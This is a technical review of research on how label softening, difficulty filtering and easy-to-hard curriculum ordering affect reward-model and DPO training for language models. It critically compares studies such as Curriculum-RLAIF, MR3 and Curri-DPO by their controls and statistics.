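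Gao and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.4 for every pair and saw almost no benefit. This isn't surprising, because a uniform setting gives the cat's egg pair the same target gap as the "INFUSE" pair. Smoothing makes more sense when $\alpha$ depends on the pair. For a near-tie labelled 55 to 45, smoothing reduces the push from a gap of zero from 0.5 to 0.05. This matches the average push from many hard labels, without the scatter. Wang and colleagues smoothed only the labels with negative mean gaps and combined this with a required gap that grew with preference strength. Their reward model was more stable in reinforcement learning than one trained with the required gap alone. Smoothing also reduced overfitting on the strongest 10% of pairs, so it can help at both ends of the difficulty range.

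Annotators can state the strength of a preference themselves by marking a response as "slightly better", "better" or "much better". *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares three common ways to use these ordinal labels. Margin methods subtract a fixed amount from the model's gap before calculating the loss, so the model must separate clear pairs more widely. Scaling multiplies the loss by the stated strength. Soft labels turn each strength into a probability. The table shows how strongly one label pushes the model's gap when that gap is zero, using typical settings for each method.

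| Stated preference | Margin of 3, 2 or 1 | Loss multiplied by 3, 2 or 1 | Soft label of 0.95, 0.85 or 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much better | 0.95 | 1.5 | 0.45 |
| Better | 0.88 | 1.0 | 0.35 |
| Slightly better | 0.73 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

All three methods give weak preferences less influence than strong ones, but only soft labels give them a finite target for the reward gap, here about 1.1 for "slightly better". With the other two, the model can keep lowering its loss by widening the gap, even on a near-tie.

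Afsharrad and colleagues object that developers choose all of these numbers by hand. Their alternative learns thresholds that divide the range of reward gaps into the possible answers. If $s$ is the gap and $\zeta_1$ and $\zeta_2$ are the lower and upper thresholds for "slightly better", then

$$P(\text{slightly better}) = \sigma(\zeta_2 - s) - \sigma(\zeta_1 - s)$$

With thresholds of 0.5 and 1.5, this probability is highest at a gap of 1. A "slightly better" label therefore moves both a gap of 0 and a gap of 4 toward 1.

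The tests of the method covered three base models, two datasets and two benchmarks. The main version, which uses the same thresholds in both directions, had the best average in 7 of the 12 combinations. Simpler methods did best in four of the other five, so learned thresholds are a reasonable default but not clearly the best choice.

Afsharrad and colleagues also compared their method with a plain Bradley–Terry model on Llama-3.1-8B. Errors on RewardBench fell from 433 to 282, and the average score gap on those errors fell by 87%. The drop in the number of errors is more convincing, because the 87% may partly reflect a difference in scale. Training for eight passes over the data could have inflated all of the plain model's gaps, and the thresholds' own penalty on large values could have shrunk the gaps of the model trained with their method.

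Softer labels still depend on a good estimate of preference strength. The strength labels in HelpSteer3 come from filtered data, and annotators are least consistent on the slight preferences that matter most here. Khorasani and colleagues propose uncertainty-normalized margins for DPO. To illustrate the idea, suppose several scorers give an average gap of 2. Dividing that gap by their standard deviation gives 4 if the standard deviation is 0.5, but only 0.5 if it is 4. A result near zero can mean that every scorer sees a tie or that the scorers strongly disagree. Extra human labels are more likely to be worth their cost when the scorers disagree, because there may be a real difference for people to find.

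## Does easy-to-hard order improve a separately trained reward model?

Filtering and softer labels change how much influence a pair has, whereas a curriculum can keep every pair and label the same and change only when the model trains on them. The most detailed test of this on reward models comes from Lin and colleagues' work on their method, Curriculum-RLAIF. RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback) replaces RLHF's human annotators with an AI model.

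Lin and colleagues created pairs whose difficulty they roughly knew in advance. They could have sorted existing pairs by the gap between a large reward model's scores, which tends to be wider when people are more confident in their preference, but scoring every pair takes a lot of compute.

### Building easy, intermediate and hard pairs

A language model can be instructed to answer a prompt well, instructed to answer it badly, or given no instruction beyond the prompt. In one example, a user complains about a neighbour who plays loud music all night. The response instructed to be harmless sympathises about the lost sleep, and the one instructed to be harmful swears. Two responses generated without such instructions are much closer in quality than these. One suggests a polite request, and the other says "that must be tough".

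Lin and colleagues combined these responses into four kinds of pairs and trained the reward model on one kind at a time.

| Stage | Chosen response | Rejected response | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Contrastive pairs | Guided to be good | Guided to be bad | The instructions |
| 2. Bridging pairs | Unguided | Guided to be bad | The instructions |
| 3. Bridging pairs | Guided to be good | Unguided | The instructions |
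| 4. Random pairs | Better of two unguided responses | The other one | LLaMA-3.3-70B |

Each stage uses a quarter of the prompts, so the 70-billion-parameter annotator has to label only a quarter of the pairs.

The labels in the first three stages depend on the model following its instructions. To check this for the bridging pairs, Lin and colleagues asked GPT-4o which response was better. When LLaMA-3-8B wrote the responses, GPT-4o chose the response labeled worse in 4% to 9% of cases. The rate was 11% to 15% for the smaller Gemma-1-2B and 1% to 3% for Qwen2.5-32B. For all three models and all three tasks, GPT-4o's choice matched the label more often in stage 2 than in stage 3, which supports this order.

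### The order comparison

Lin and colleagues trained the reward model with the usual Bradley–Terry loss, then used it to train a language model by reinforcement learning. They used GPT-4o to compare the language model's responses before and after this training on 1,000 prompts. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the model did better after training, so it measures the reward model only through its effect on the language model.

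The table gives the results for LLaMA-3-8B. The last two rows come from models that trained on one kind of pair throughout.

| Training data and order | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four stages, easy to hard | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Four stages, shuffled | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Four stages, reversed | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Contrastive pairs only | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
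| Random pairs only | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

Easy-to-hard order also did best with the other two models, and it beat the shuffled stages by 6 to 8 points in all nine comparisons. Lin and colleagues don't report the spread between runs for the shuffled and reversed orders. But the easy-to-hard results are averages of five runs, with standard deviations of 0.01 to 0.03, so nine gaps of this size are unlikely to be due to chance.

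Comparing every model with the same weak opponent makes the gaps between them look small. If GPT-4o's choices followed the Bradley–Terry model, a model with a win rate of 0.93 against the original model would beat one with a win rate of 0.86 about 68% of the time.

### Shuffled stages are not ordinary training

Lin and colleagues describe their "disordered" curriculum as one that shuffles the "learning courses" to test whether the order of the stages matters. The appendix on curriculum designs doesn't define it further, but whole stages probably changed places while the pairs stayed in their blocks. A model might then train on random pairs first and finish on a long run of contrastive ones, whereas in ordinary training every batch contains a random mixture of pairs.

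This matters because training in blocks can make a model forget earlier material. Qwen2.5-32B seems to have forgotten most of what it learned from the three harder stages when it was trained in the reversed order, which ends on contrastive pairs. Its win rates were 0.89, 0.91 and 0.87, almost identical to the 0.89, 0.92 and 0.87 it reached with contrastive pairs alone. A full shuffle wouldn't have this problem, so the comparison with shuffled stages probably exaggerates the benefit of a curriculum over ordinary training.

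Forgetting can't explain the whole result, though. The easy-to-hard order ends on random pairs, yet it beat training on random pairs alone by 4 to 9 points across the three models and tasks, so the earlier stages must have contributed something.

It is less clear that the earlier pairs helped because they were easier. Random pairs differ from the others in difficulty, but also in who labelled them and how the responses were written. They are the only pairs in which both responses are unguided, like those the reward model has to score during reinforcement learning. Training on them last may help because of this similarity. Researchers could test whether the benefit comes from difficulty by keeping the random pairs last and reversing the first three stages. If it does, the new order should do clearly worse than the original.

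Another of Lin and colleagues' designs, the anchored curriculum, suggests that random pairs at the end aren't essential. In this design, the model writes a better and a worse version of an unguided response. Training begins with better against worse, continues with original against worse, and ends with better against original. The curriculum contains no random pairs, but LLaMA-3-8B still reached 0.89, 0.90 and 0.90.

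Another design moved gradually from contrastive to random pairs, without bridging pairs. Compared with training on random pairs alone, it gained 3 points on every task for Gemma-1-2B, gained less than 1 point on average for LLaMA-3-8B, and lost 1 point on every task for Qwen2.5-32B. Starting with easy pairs and ending with hard ones is therefore not enough to produce the gains of the four-stage curriculum.

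The learning rate can add a further difference, because developers often lower it as training goes on. If it falls linearly to zero over four equal stages, pairs in the first stage get 44% of the total update size and pairs in the last get 6%. Easy-to-hard order then gives hard pairs less weight, much as a softer label would. A shuffled run that gave pairs of each difficulty the same weights as in the ordered run would show whether the order itself adds anything.

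### How much comes from the order and how much from the pairs?

Lin and colleagues also tested curricula that sort pairs by score gap, with scores from either the reward model being trained or a large external one. They ran each curriculum on random pairs alone and on the mixture of all four kinds of pairs. The table shows win rates averaged over the three tasks.

| Pairs | Order | Gemma-1-2B | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-32B |
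|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs only | No curriculum | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Random pairs only | Sorted by the model in training | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Random pairs only | Sorted by an outside model | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| All four kinds | Sorted by the model in training | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| All four kinds | Sorted by an outside model | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| All four kinds | The four stages | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.96 |

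The first three rows are the study's closest test against ordinary training, because the kind of pair stays the same. Sorting by the model in training gained about 5 points for the smallest model and 2 for the others. Sorting by the outside model gained 4 points for the smallest model and nothing for the others. A third curriculum, based on the implicit reward gap, gained about 1 point for each model.

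Changing the pairs while keeping the sorting method added 2 to 3 points in the table. With the same mixture, sorting pairs with the model being trained nearly matched the four stages, and did better on summarization with LLaMA-3-8B (0.95 against 0.92). The main practical advantage of the four stages is that they need no scoring.

The results don't include a model trained on all four kinds of pairs in a full shuffle. If the mixture had helped a shuffled model about as much as it helped the sorted ones, the full shuffle would have scored roughly 0.86, 0.90 and 0.93. The four stages would then have beaten it by 3 to 5 points, about half their lead over the shuffled stages. This is only an estimate, but it fits the gains from sorting random pairs better than the larger lead does.

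In the first version of the paper, from 2025, Lin and colleagues wrote that the sorted curricula start with the *smallest* gaps, which would be hard-to-easy order. The published version puts the largest gaps first, and its plots of the gaps at each stage show the same order, so the earlier wording was probably a mistake. If that wording had been correct, good results from sorted curricula would have been evidence against easy-to-hard order.

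### Does the reward model itself get better?

GPT-4o may share some biases toward superficial features with the model that labelled the random pairs, and Lin and colleagues report win rates without correcting for length. They also tested the reward models directly by measuring how often they gave the higher score to the response that a human annotator had preferred. These are the results for LLaMA-3-8B.

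| Reward model's training | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive pairs only | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Random pairs only | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Four stages, easy to hard | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

Measured against human labels, the four-stage model was 5 to 7 points more accurate than the one trained on random pairs, so its advantage doesn't depend on GPT-4o's judgments. On summaries, it improved most on pairs where annotators had reported low confidence. But Lin and colleagues didn't run this test on the shuffled or reversed orders, so the evidence that the order itself helps comes only from GPT-4o's judgments.

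The harmlessness and helpfulness accuracies are also surprisingly high. Both tasks use Anthropic's data, where researchers and crowd workers agreed 63% of the time. If all pairs are equally hard, this implies that each person is right about 75% of the time, so even a perfect model could match a single label only about 75% of the time. The test pairs may have been clearer than average, or labellers may agree more with one another than with researchers. The differences between the rows are more informative than the absolute accuracies.

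Lin and colleagues also report a benefit on MMLU, which tests general knowledge rather than preferences. LLaMA-3-8B's score fell from 68.2% to 66.8% after reinforcement learning with the conventional reward model, but was 68.3% with the four-stage reward model. They suggest that hard pairs early in training cause erratic updates that damage existing knowledge. That could happen to the reward model, but the language model tested on MMLU was never trained on the pairs. A simpler explanation is that the four-stage reward model is more accurate. As before, the comparison changes both the data and the order.

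### A full shuffle with reward models that reason

*MR3* (Anugraha, Hung and colleagues, 2025) compared easy-to-hard order with a full shuffle of individual examples. Its reward models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. They are trained to reproduce reasoning from a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, token by token, rather than with a Bradley–Terry loss.

The training set has 100,000 examples in 72 languages. About 36% are pairs with human preferences, from HelpSteer3 and Chatbot Arena. The rest are mostly safety classifications and knowledge questions.

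Anugraha and colleagues measured difficulty by having a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, judge each example five times. The fewer correct answers the model gave, the harder they ranked the example, and they sorted ties by length. For a human-labelled pair, the "correct" answer is the human's choice, so this measure can't distinguish close pairs from mislabelled ones.

Anugraha and colleagues dropped examples that the smaller model always got right, and examples that the larger model got wrong in any of the three combinations of prompt and reasoning language they tried. The second filter removes many pairs on which a strong model disagrees with the human label, including many mislabelled ones. Easy-to-hard training on these data therefore doesn't end on the least reliable labels, whereas it could on an unfiltered dataset.

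Qwen3-4B was trained separately on each of six data orderings. The validation column gives Kendall's tau on human-labelled pairs from HelpSteer3, and the last column gives the average score on seven benchmarks, four of which test preferences.

| Order | Validation | Test average |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to hard | 0.478 | 82.09 |
| Full shuffle | 0.458 | 81.66 |
| Hard to easy | 0.465 | 81.58 |
| English first, shuffled | 0.452 | 81.71 |
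| English first, easy to hard | 0.380 | 80.25 |
| English first, hard to easy | 0.463 | 81.58 |

Easy-to-hard order beat the full shuffle by 0.43 points on the test average. The full shuffle improved on the untrained model's score of 79.63 by about 2 points. The sorted model did better than the shuffled one on six of the seven benchmarks, by 0.2 to 0.8 points, and worse on the safety benchmark, by 0.8.

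The difference is larger than the spread across five runs. But those runs probably only repeated the evaluation of one trained model, in which case they don't show how much the result would vary with retraining. Anugraha and colleagues also chose the easy-to-hard order because it had the best validation score of the six orders, and choosing this way tends to overstate how well the winner does on that measure.

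The other rows are a stronger reason for caution. Hard-to-easy order also beat the shuffle on validation, and it was only 0.08 points behind on the tests. When English examples came first, hard-to-easy order instead beat easy-to-hard by 1.3 points. If starting with easy examples helped in general, it should have helped there too. The two easy-to-hard runs differ by 1.8 points, so the order of the languages mattered more than whether the examples were shuffled or sorted by difficulty.

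### The missing test on human-labelled pairs

Lin and colleagues trained on AI-generated labels and apparently shuffled only the stages. Anugraha and colleagues used a full shuffle, but most of their data weren't human preferences and their reward model wasn't a Bradley–Terry model. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have trained an ordinary reward model on human-labelled pairs and compared easy-to-hard order with a full shuffle. Such a study may exist, since this literature is large and papers often report such comparisons only in an appendix.

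Related studies use a curriculum to train the language model rather than a separate reward model. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) trains a language model on the fixed reward models of different users in turn, moving gradually toward users who are hard to satisfy. Using the same intermediate reward models in random order gave worse results throughout. Other curricula, including those of Pang and colleagues and *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), train the language model directly on the preference pairs.

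The missing experiment could use MultiPref, which has four judgments per pair, so researchers could sort pairs by human votes instead of a model's scores. They could train the same reward model on the same labels from easy to hard, from hard to easy, and in fully shuffled order, with several random seeds for each. A fourth run could add harder pairs gradually while keeping the easy ones, as in Bengio and colleagues' definition of a curriculum. If that run did better than a single easy-to-hard pass, a likely reason would be that the model forgets what it learned from easy pairs once it stops training on them.

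If the effect is as small as in *MR3*, detecting it would require a large test set. Suppose two reward models rank 10% of test pairs differently and one is truly 1 percentage point more accurate. Researchers would need about 7,800 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, before allowing for variation between training runs.

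## Does easy-to-hard order improve direct preference optimization?

DPO has no separate reward model, so the order of the pairs directly affects the language model. Several research groups report gains from training on easy pairs first, but their curricula also change other things, such as how often easy pairs appear in training, how much each pair changes the model, and which reference model the loss uses.

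### The first curricula for DPO

Pattnaik, Maheshwary and colleagues (2024) introduced Curry-DPO, also spelled Curri-DPO, in *Enhancing Alignment using Curriculum Learning & Ranked Preferences*. They took 5,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, which has four GPT-4-rated responses per prompt, and paired the best response with each of the other three. The easiest pair is the best and worst responses, and the hardest is the best and second-best. Training has three stages, starting with the easiest pair for every prompt. The model trained in each stage becomes the reference model for the next.

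Every stage uses the same prompts and chosen responses, so harder topics can't explain why the later pairs are harder. The table shows results for Zephyr-7B, with GPT-4 as the judge. The win rates compare each model with its version before preference training.

| Training data and method | MT-Bench | WizardLM questions | UltraFeedback test prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest pairs only | 7.08 | 83.4% | 82.9% |
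| Hardest pairs only | 6.84 | 77.1% | 78.6% |
| All three kinds, shuffled | 6.91 | 74.7% | 79.3% |
| Sorted, one run, fixed reference | 7.04 | 73.1% | 77.5% |
| Sorted, three stages, fixed reference | 6.94 | 81.6% | 83.2% |
| Sorted, three stages, updated reference | 7.43 | 87.1% | 87.9% |

In a single run with a fixed reference model, sorting the pairs from easy to hard raised the MT-Bench score slightly but lowered both win rates by almost two points. Splitting the sorted data into three stages raised the WizardLM win rate by 8.5 points, with the same order and reference model. The learning-rate schedule probably restarted at each stage, which would change how much each kind of pair affected the model. Updating the reference model added another 0.49 to the MT-Bench score and about 5 points to each win rate. The study has no run that updates the reference model while training on shuffled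 pairs, so this last gain may have little to do with order.

Updating the reference model changes the loss. Suppose that training on the easiest pairs has already given a harder pair an implicit gap of 2. With the old reference model, that pair's gradient has a weight of $\sigma(-2)$, or 0.12. With the current model as the reference, the gap returns to zero and the weight rises to 0.5. The penalty for moving away from the reference is also measured from the current model, so the model can end up further from where it began. Updating the reference does not always help. When Pattnaik and colleagues sorted the pairs by the model's own probabilities instead of GPT-4's ratings, it raised the WizardLM win rate from 77.4% to 85.5% but lowered the MT-Bench score from 7.36 to 7.01.

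The better evidence for order comes from Tulu-13B, a larger model trained on the same three kinds of pairs in both orders. Easy-to-hard order scored 7.05 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.98 for hard-to-easy. Its win rates were also higher, at 76.1% versus 70.6% on WizardLM and 69.4% versus 66.1% on UltraFeedback. These results suggest that order matters, at least when training is split into separate stages. But which pairs come last may matter more than which come first. Hard-to-easy training ends on comparisons with the worst response, and the model can get these right without learning fine distinctions.

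Croitoru, Hondru and colleagues (2024), in *Curriculum Direct Preference Optimization for Diffusion and Consistency Models*, applied the same idea to models that generate images from text. A reward model scored the images for each prompt, and a pair counted as easy if its two scores were far apart. The researchers divided the pairs into five levels and added one level at a time, keeping the earlier ones, as in Bengio and colleagues' definition of a curriculum. They trained for 400 steps after adding each of the first four levels, then used all five for the remaining 8,400 of the 10,000 steps. If order made a difference, it came from the first 16% of training.

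Curriculum DPO scored higher than ordinary DPO on every task, with two image generators. On one set of prompts, the average human-preference score rose from 0.299 to 0.324 with a latent consistency model, which generates images in a few steps, and from 0.283 to 0.286 with Stable Diffusion. The reward model that produced these scores had also ranked the training images, so Croitoru and colleagues asked nine of their collaborators, friends and relatives to rate images from 1 to 5. The images appeared in random order, and the raters didn't know which method had made them. The average rating for matching the prompt rose from 2.85 to 3.44 for the first generator and from 2.82 to 3.18 for the second.

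The human check was necessary because the reward model scored Stable Diffusion's images higher after ordinary DPO than before it, while people's ratings of their visual appeal fell from 3.51 to 2.91. With the curriculum, the human rating was 3.66.

Adding levels one at a time also makes easy pairs a larger share of the training data. With 500 images per prompt and levels based on the distance between two images' ranks, the easiest level would hold about 4% of all pairs but supply about 9% of the pairs seen in training. The experiments used score differences instead of ranks, so the actual shares will differ, but a shuffled run with the same mix would be a fairer baseline. Croitoru and colleagues also describe a minimum gap that keeps indistinguishable pairs out of training. In their published formula, the lower limit of the last level is zero, which excludes only exact ties, so it's unclear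 how much this rule contributed. The follow-up, *Curriculum-DPO++* (2026), keeps these stages and adds a curriculum for the model.

### Sorting by the prompt as well as the pair

The best control for training in stages comes from *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, which Li, Geng and colleagues presented at the KDD conference in August 2026. They argue that the gap between two responses captures only part of a pair's difficulty, because the prompt can be simple or complex. To measure *prompt complexity*, they sample ten responses to a prompt $x$ and calculate the perplexity of each, which is how surprising the text is to a separate language model. Complexity is the spread of these values:

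$$\text{PC}(x) = \text{standard deviation of } \text{PPL}(y_1 \mid x), \ldots, \text{PPL}(y_{10} \mid x)$$

A simple sum gets nearly the same answer each time, so its complexity is low. A request for a short story could score high just because it allows many different answers, even if each is easy to write. Still, the measure had a rank correlation of 0.68 with people's ratings of how complex 500 prompts were, and only 0.31 with prompt length.

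The second measure, *pairwise distinguishability*, is the absolute gap between GPT-4's scores for the two responses. Its correlation with prompt complexity on UltraFeedback was only 0.12. Li and colleagues divided each measure into three levels, giving a grid of nine cells, and trained on one cell at a time. Their best fixed order on UltraFeedback moves diagonally from simple prompts with clear pairs to complex prompts with close pairs. Training on each new cell also includes some pairs from the previous one, and the current model replaces the reference model whenever it has drifted far enough from it.

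The control used the same nine stages, the same mixing and the same rule for updating the reference model, but assigned pairs to stages at random. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback and Qwen2.5-7B on OpenAssistant, a dataset with human rankings. Each figure is an average over five training runs.

| Training | MT-Bench, UltraFeedback | Arena-Hard, UltraFeedback | MT-Bench, OpenAssistant |
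|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 8.15 | 35.2% | 7.68 |
| Random stages | 8.08 | 34.5% | 7.60 |
| Sorted by prompt complexity | 8.12 | 35.9% | 7.65 |
| Sorted by distinguishability | 8.28 | 38.5% | 7.82 |
| Best fixed order using both | 8.48 | 41.2% | 8.02 |
| Order chosen during training | 8.52 | 41.8% | 8.05 |

Sorting by distinguishability beat the random stages by 0.20 on MT-Bench, and the best order using both measures beat them by 0.40. Scores varied by only about 0.05 between runs, so chance is unlikely to explain these gains. Neither the division into stages nor the updated reference models can explain them, since the random stages had both. Standard DPO did slightly better than the random stages, and sorting by distinguishability beat it by 0.13.

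For the last row, the researchers measured after each stage how much it had reduced the validation loss on the remaining cells, and trained next on the cell with the largest reduction. The resulting order largely followed the diagonal order, with a Kendall's tau of 0.82. This supports the diagonal order, but choosing the order automatically brings only a small extra gain.

Three people also compared responses to 300 prompts without knowing which model had written them. They preferred responses from the model trained in the best fixed order in 58.3% of comparisons with standard DPO, and preferred standard DPO in 27.0%. They also preferred that model in 51.7% of comparisons with the one ordered by distinguishability alone, and preferred the latter in 32.3%. The human evaluation did not include the model trained on random stages, so the direct evidence that order matters comes from AI judges.

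Random stages don't control for the learning rate. The rate in this study rose over the first tenth of training, then fell along a cosine curve. If one such schedule covered nine stages of equal length, the final stage would contribute about 0.3% of the total update size, compared with an equal share of 11%. The last three stages together would contribute 7% instead of 33%. Those stages contain the complex prompts with close or fairly close pairs in the sorted run, but an ordinary mixture in the random run. As with reward models, part of the gain from sorting could therefore come from giving the hardest pairs less weight, which is a milder form of the filtering in Selective DPO.

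Li and colleagues also reversed 20% of the labels at random. The MT-Bench score fell by 0.30 with the curriculum and by 0.47 with standard DPO, and they attribute the smaller drop to "natural noise filtering". But distinguishability is an absolute gap, so a pair stays in the same cell when its label is reversed. The reversed labels were therefore spread evenly over the stages, and ordering the pairs could not filter them out. Something else must have made the curriculum more robust. Perhaps the early, clear pairs had more influence, and the model learned more about the general direction from each correct label among them.

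### Does the gradient argument explain the gains?

Li and colleagues support their two measures with an argument about noise in training. They split the DPO gradient for each pair into the weight $w = \sigma(-\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the implicit reward gap, and the direction of the update, $g$. If $w$ and $g$ are independent, the variance of the gradient has two parts:

$$\text{Var}(wg) = \mathbb{E}[w]^2\,\text{Var}(g) + \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert g\rVert^2\big]\,\text{Var}(w)$$

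They argue that complex prompts make the direction vary, and that close pairs make the weight vary because their implicit gaps fluctuate around zero. Sorting by both measures would then keep both kinds of noise low early in training.

The claim about close pairs doesn't fit the shape of the logistic function. The weight is close to one half when the gap is near zero, so gaps between −0.2 and 0.2 give weights only between 0.45 and 0.55. To get weights from 0.05 to 0.95, the gaps must range from about 3 to −3, which means the model ranks some pairs correctly and others wrongly, both with high confidence. Near-ties would not normally produce this pattern.

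The second part of the variance is also small when the gaps are near zero. If the gaps have a standard deviation of 0.2, the variance of the weight is about 0.0025, while the squared average weight is 0.25. Unless nearly all pairs push the model in the same direction, the weights account for only about 1% of the total variance. At the start of training, and each time the current model becomes the reference, every weight is one half, so their share is exactly zero.

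The researchers' measurements are hard to reconcile with the argument. From low to high distinguishability, the variance of the gradient's size rose from 1.82 × 10⁻⁴ to 3.71 × 10⁻⁴ for simple prompts and from 5.91 × 10⁻⁴ to 9.85 × 10⁻⁴ for complex prompts. By the study's definition, high distinguishability means a clear pair, so clear pairs had noisier gradients and an easy-first order would begin with more noise. That is plausible, since responses with few words in common give a larger $g$. However, Li and colleagues interpret the high end as the difficult one, so the columns may follow the ranks of their grid, where a higher number means a closer pair. The measurements would then agree with their prediction, but still not with the explanation based on the weights.

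The proof also needs $w$ and $g$ to be independent, which Li and colleagues infer from the low correlation between prompt complexity and distinguishability. But $w$ and $g$ both depend on the same model and the same two responses, so they can be related even when the two measures of difficulty are not. Sorting also makes pairs more alike within a stage but less alike between stages, so the direction of training changes more from one stage to the next, and the variance over the whole run isn't removed. These problems don't invalidate the measured gains, but the gains need another explanation.

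### Easy pairs, sorted and shuffled

Gao and colleagues compared training on pairs from easy to hard with removing the hard pairs. They ranked pairs by validation loss and trained four models on two datasets in three ways: on all pairs in random order, on all pairs from easy to hard, and on only the easiest pairs in random order. The easiest pairs made up 60% of the smaller dataset and 50% of UltraFeedback. They evaluated the models at several points during a single pass over the data and repeated each run with three random seeds.

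After seeing the same easy pairs, the sorted run and the shuffled easy run performed similarly, and both did better than random order on the full dataset. The sorted run's performance fell when it went on to the hard pairs. Gao and colleagues concluded that most of the benefit came from leaving out difficult pairs rather than from the order. They show these results only as curves, so order could still have a small effect. If they chose the cut-off because the sorted run peaked there, the comparison favoured the sorted run, which would make the shuffled run's similar performance stronger evidence for their conclusion.

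The researchers ran two further tests to look for other causes of the late decline. The model might have forgotten the easy pairs once it stopped training on them, so they added a share of randomly chosen pairs to every batch. This did not help, and neither did raising or lowering the learning rate. Both tests used only Mistral-7B and the smaller dataset.

Forgetting can still happen in other kinds of staged DPO. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) trained a model first on helpfulness and then on harmlessness. After the second stage, the gap in favour of the more helpful response had grown on only 39.3% of test pairs. The losses were concentrated among pairs that were easy for the model after the first stage. Some of this could be regression to the mean, because pairs with unusually large gaps at one measurement tend to have smaller gaps at the next. The two stages also taught different goals,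 whereas a difficulty curriculum keeps the same goal throughout.

Training on hard pairs at the end hurt in Gao and colleagues' study but not in Li and colleagues'. One reason may be that they measured difficulty differently. Gao and colleagues sorted by validation loss, which puts apparent mislabels last, whereas Li and colleagues sorted by absolute score gap, which puts near-ties last, and near-ties should do less damage. The low learning rate at the end of Li and colleagues' schedule would reduce the damage further. Pang and colleagues' sorted DPO, which also beat random order, ended on near-ties too.

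### Which studies control for what?

The table compares how far each study separates order from other explanations.

| Other explanation | Pattnaik and colleagues | Croitoru and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Gao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model sees fewer hard pairs | Same pairs in the shuffled run | Not controlled | Same pairs in the random stages | Same easy pairs, sorted and shuffled |
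| Training in stages | Only in the reversed run | Not controlled | Controlled by random stages | No separate stages |
| Updated reference model | Only in the reversed run | Reference stays fixed | Same rule in the random stages | Reference stays fixed |
| Late pairs get a lower learning rate | Not controlled | Constant rate | Not controlled | Hard pairs absent from both runs |
| Judge resembles the difficulty scorer | Human rankings on OpenAssistant | Human ratings of the results | Second difficulty scorer | Different models score and judge |

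Runs that use the same pairs can still differ in how much they train on them. Pattnaik and colleagues made three passes over the shuffled pairs, but seem to have made only one pass over each kind of pair in the sorted runs. If repeated passes cause overfitting, the model trained on shuffled pairs would look worse because of the extra training.

The last row matters because the same bias could affect both the difficulty scores and the evaluation. If GPT-4 scores long answers higher, it will rate pairs with a large difference in length as easy. Training on these pairs first, with a high learning rate, then teaches the model to write long answers, which GPT-4 scores higher in the evaluation. Li and colleagues checked for this by repeating the experiment with difficulty scores from the reward model ArmoRM. The MT-Bench score was 8.45 instead of 8.48, so the gain doesn't depend on using GPT-4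 for both sorting and judging, though ArmoRM and GPT-4 could still share biases.

On OpenAssistant, where people had ranked the responses, Pattnaik and colleagues found that sorting the pairs from easy to hard in a single run raised the win rate on held-out prompts from 62.4% to 67.5%. With only 242 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 3 points. The MT-Bench score fell slightly, from 5.44 to 5.39. The largest gain again came with the updated reference model, which raised the win rate to 75.9%.

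The choice of checkpoint, the saved version of the model that researchers evaluate, can also make order seem to have an effect. Performance in a sorted run often peaks and then falls, and researchers may report the peak. If ten equally good checkpoints have independent random errors of 1 point in their scores, the best score will be about 1.5 points above the average. Checkpoints from the same run are more alike, so the bias is usually smaller, but a fair comparison must use the same selection rule for the shuffled run. Choosing the best of several orders creates the same bias, but this explains little of Li and colleagues' result. All four of their fixed orders that use both measures beat the orders that use only one, and averaging over five runs reduces the error to about 0.02 on MT-Bench.

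### Order in other language-model training

Studies outside preference learning can test the effect of order with less doubt about the labels. In *Beyond Random Sampling*, Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) studied pretraining, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. They trained models with half a billion parameters on 10 billion tokens, either shuffled or sorted by one of six measures of difficulty, such as the variety of the vocabulary. Most of the sorted runs learned faster at first, but their advantage shrank during training and, with some measures, had nearly disappeared by the end.

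To separate the effect of order from that of selection, they shuffled the data that a sorted run had used before its best checkpoint and trained a new model on it, repeating this for three curricula. The models trained on shuffled data did better than the random baseline, so part of the gain came from leaving out the later data. The sorted versions did better still, which suggests that order also contributed. This is almost the same test as Gao and colleagues' comparison of easy pairs, but the result is more favourable to order. The learning rate was constant, so a falling rate can't explain the difference, though choosing the best checkpoint may have helped the sorted runs.

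They also found that a curriculum could serve as a warm-up. A model trained first on text sorted by vocabulary and then on shuffled text stayed ahead of a model trained only on shuffled text. Its best score was 3.5% higher when the second phase started from the curriculum's best checkpoint and 2.6% higher when it started from its last checkpoint. The benefit of early order can therefore outlast the curriculum, at least in pretraining.

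Results for mathematical reasoning are less consistent. *What Makes a Good Curriculum?* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained three models on 20,000 worked solutions in shuffled, easy-to-hard and hard-to-easy order, and tested them on five benchmarks. The better direction depended on the measure of difficulty. Hard-to-easy order did better in 9 of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark when problems were sorted by the number of reasoning steps, but easy-to-hard did better in 11 of 15 when they were sorted by the complexity of the symbols.

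Some differences were large. Llama3.1-8B solved 62.5% of GSM8K problems after shuffled training, 60.4% after training in order of increasing reasoning steps, and 70.9% after training in the reverse order. On the harder MATH benchmark, the same three models scored 18.6%, 21.9% and 20.3%. Each benchmark had 512 problems, so a single score near 60% has a standard error of about 2 points, and with so many combinations some large differences will occur by chance. Jia and colleagues conclude that no curriculum is best for every model and task.

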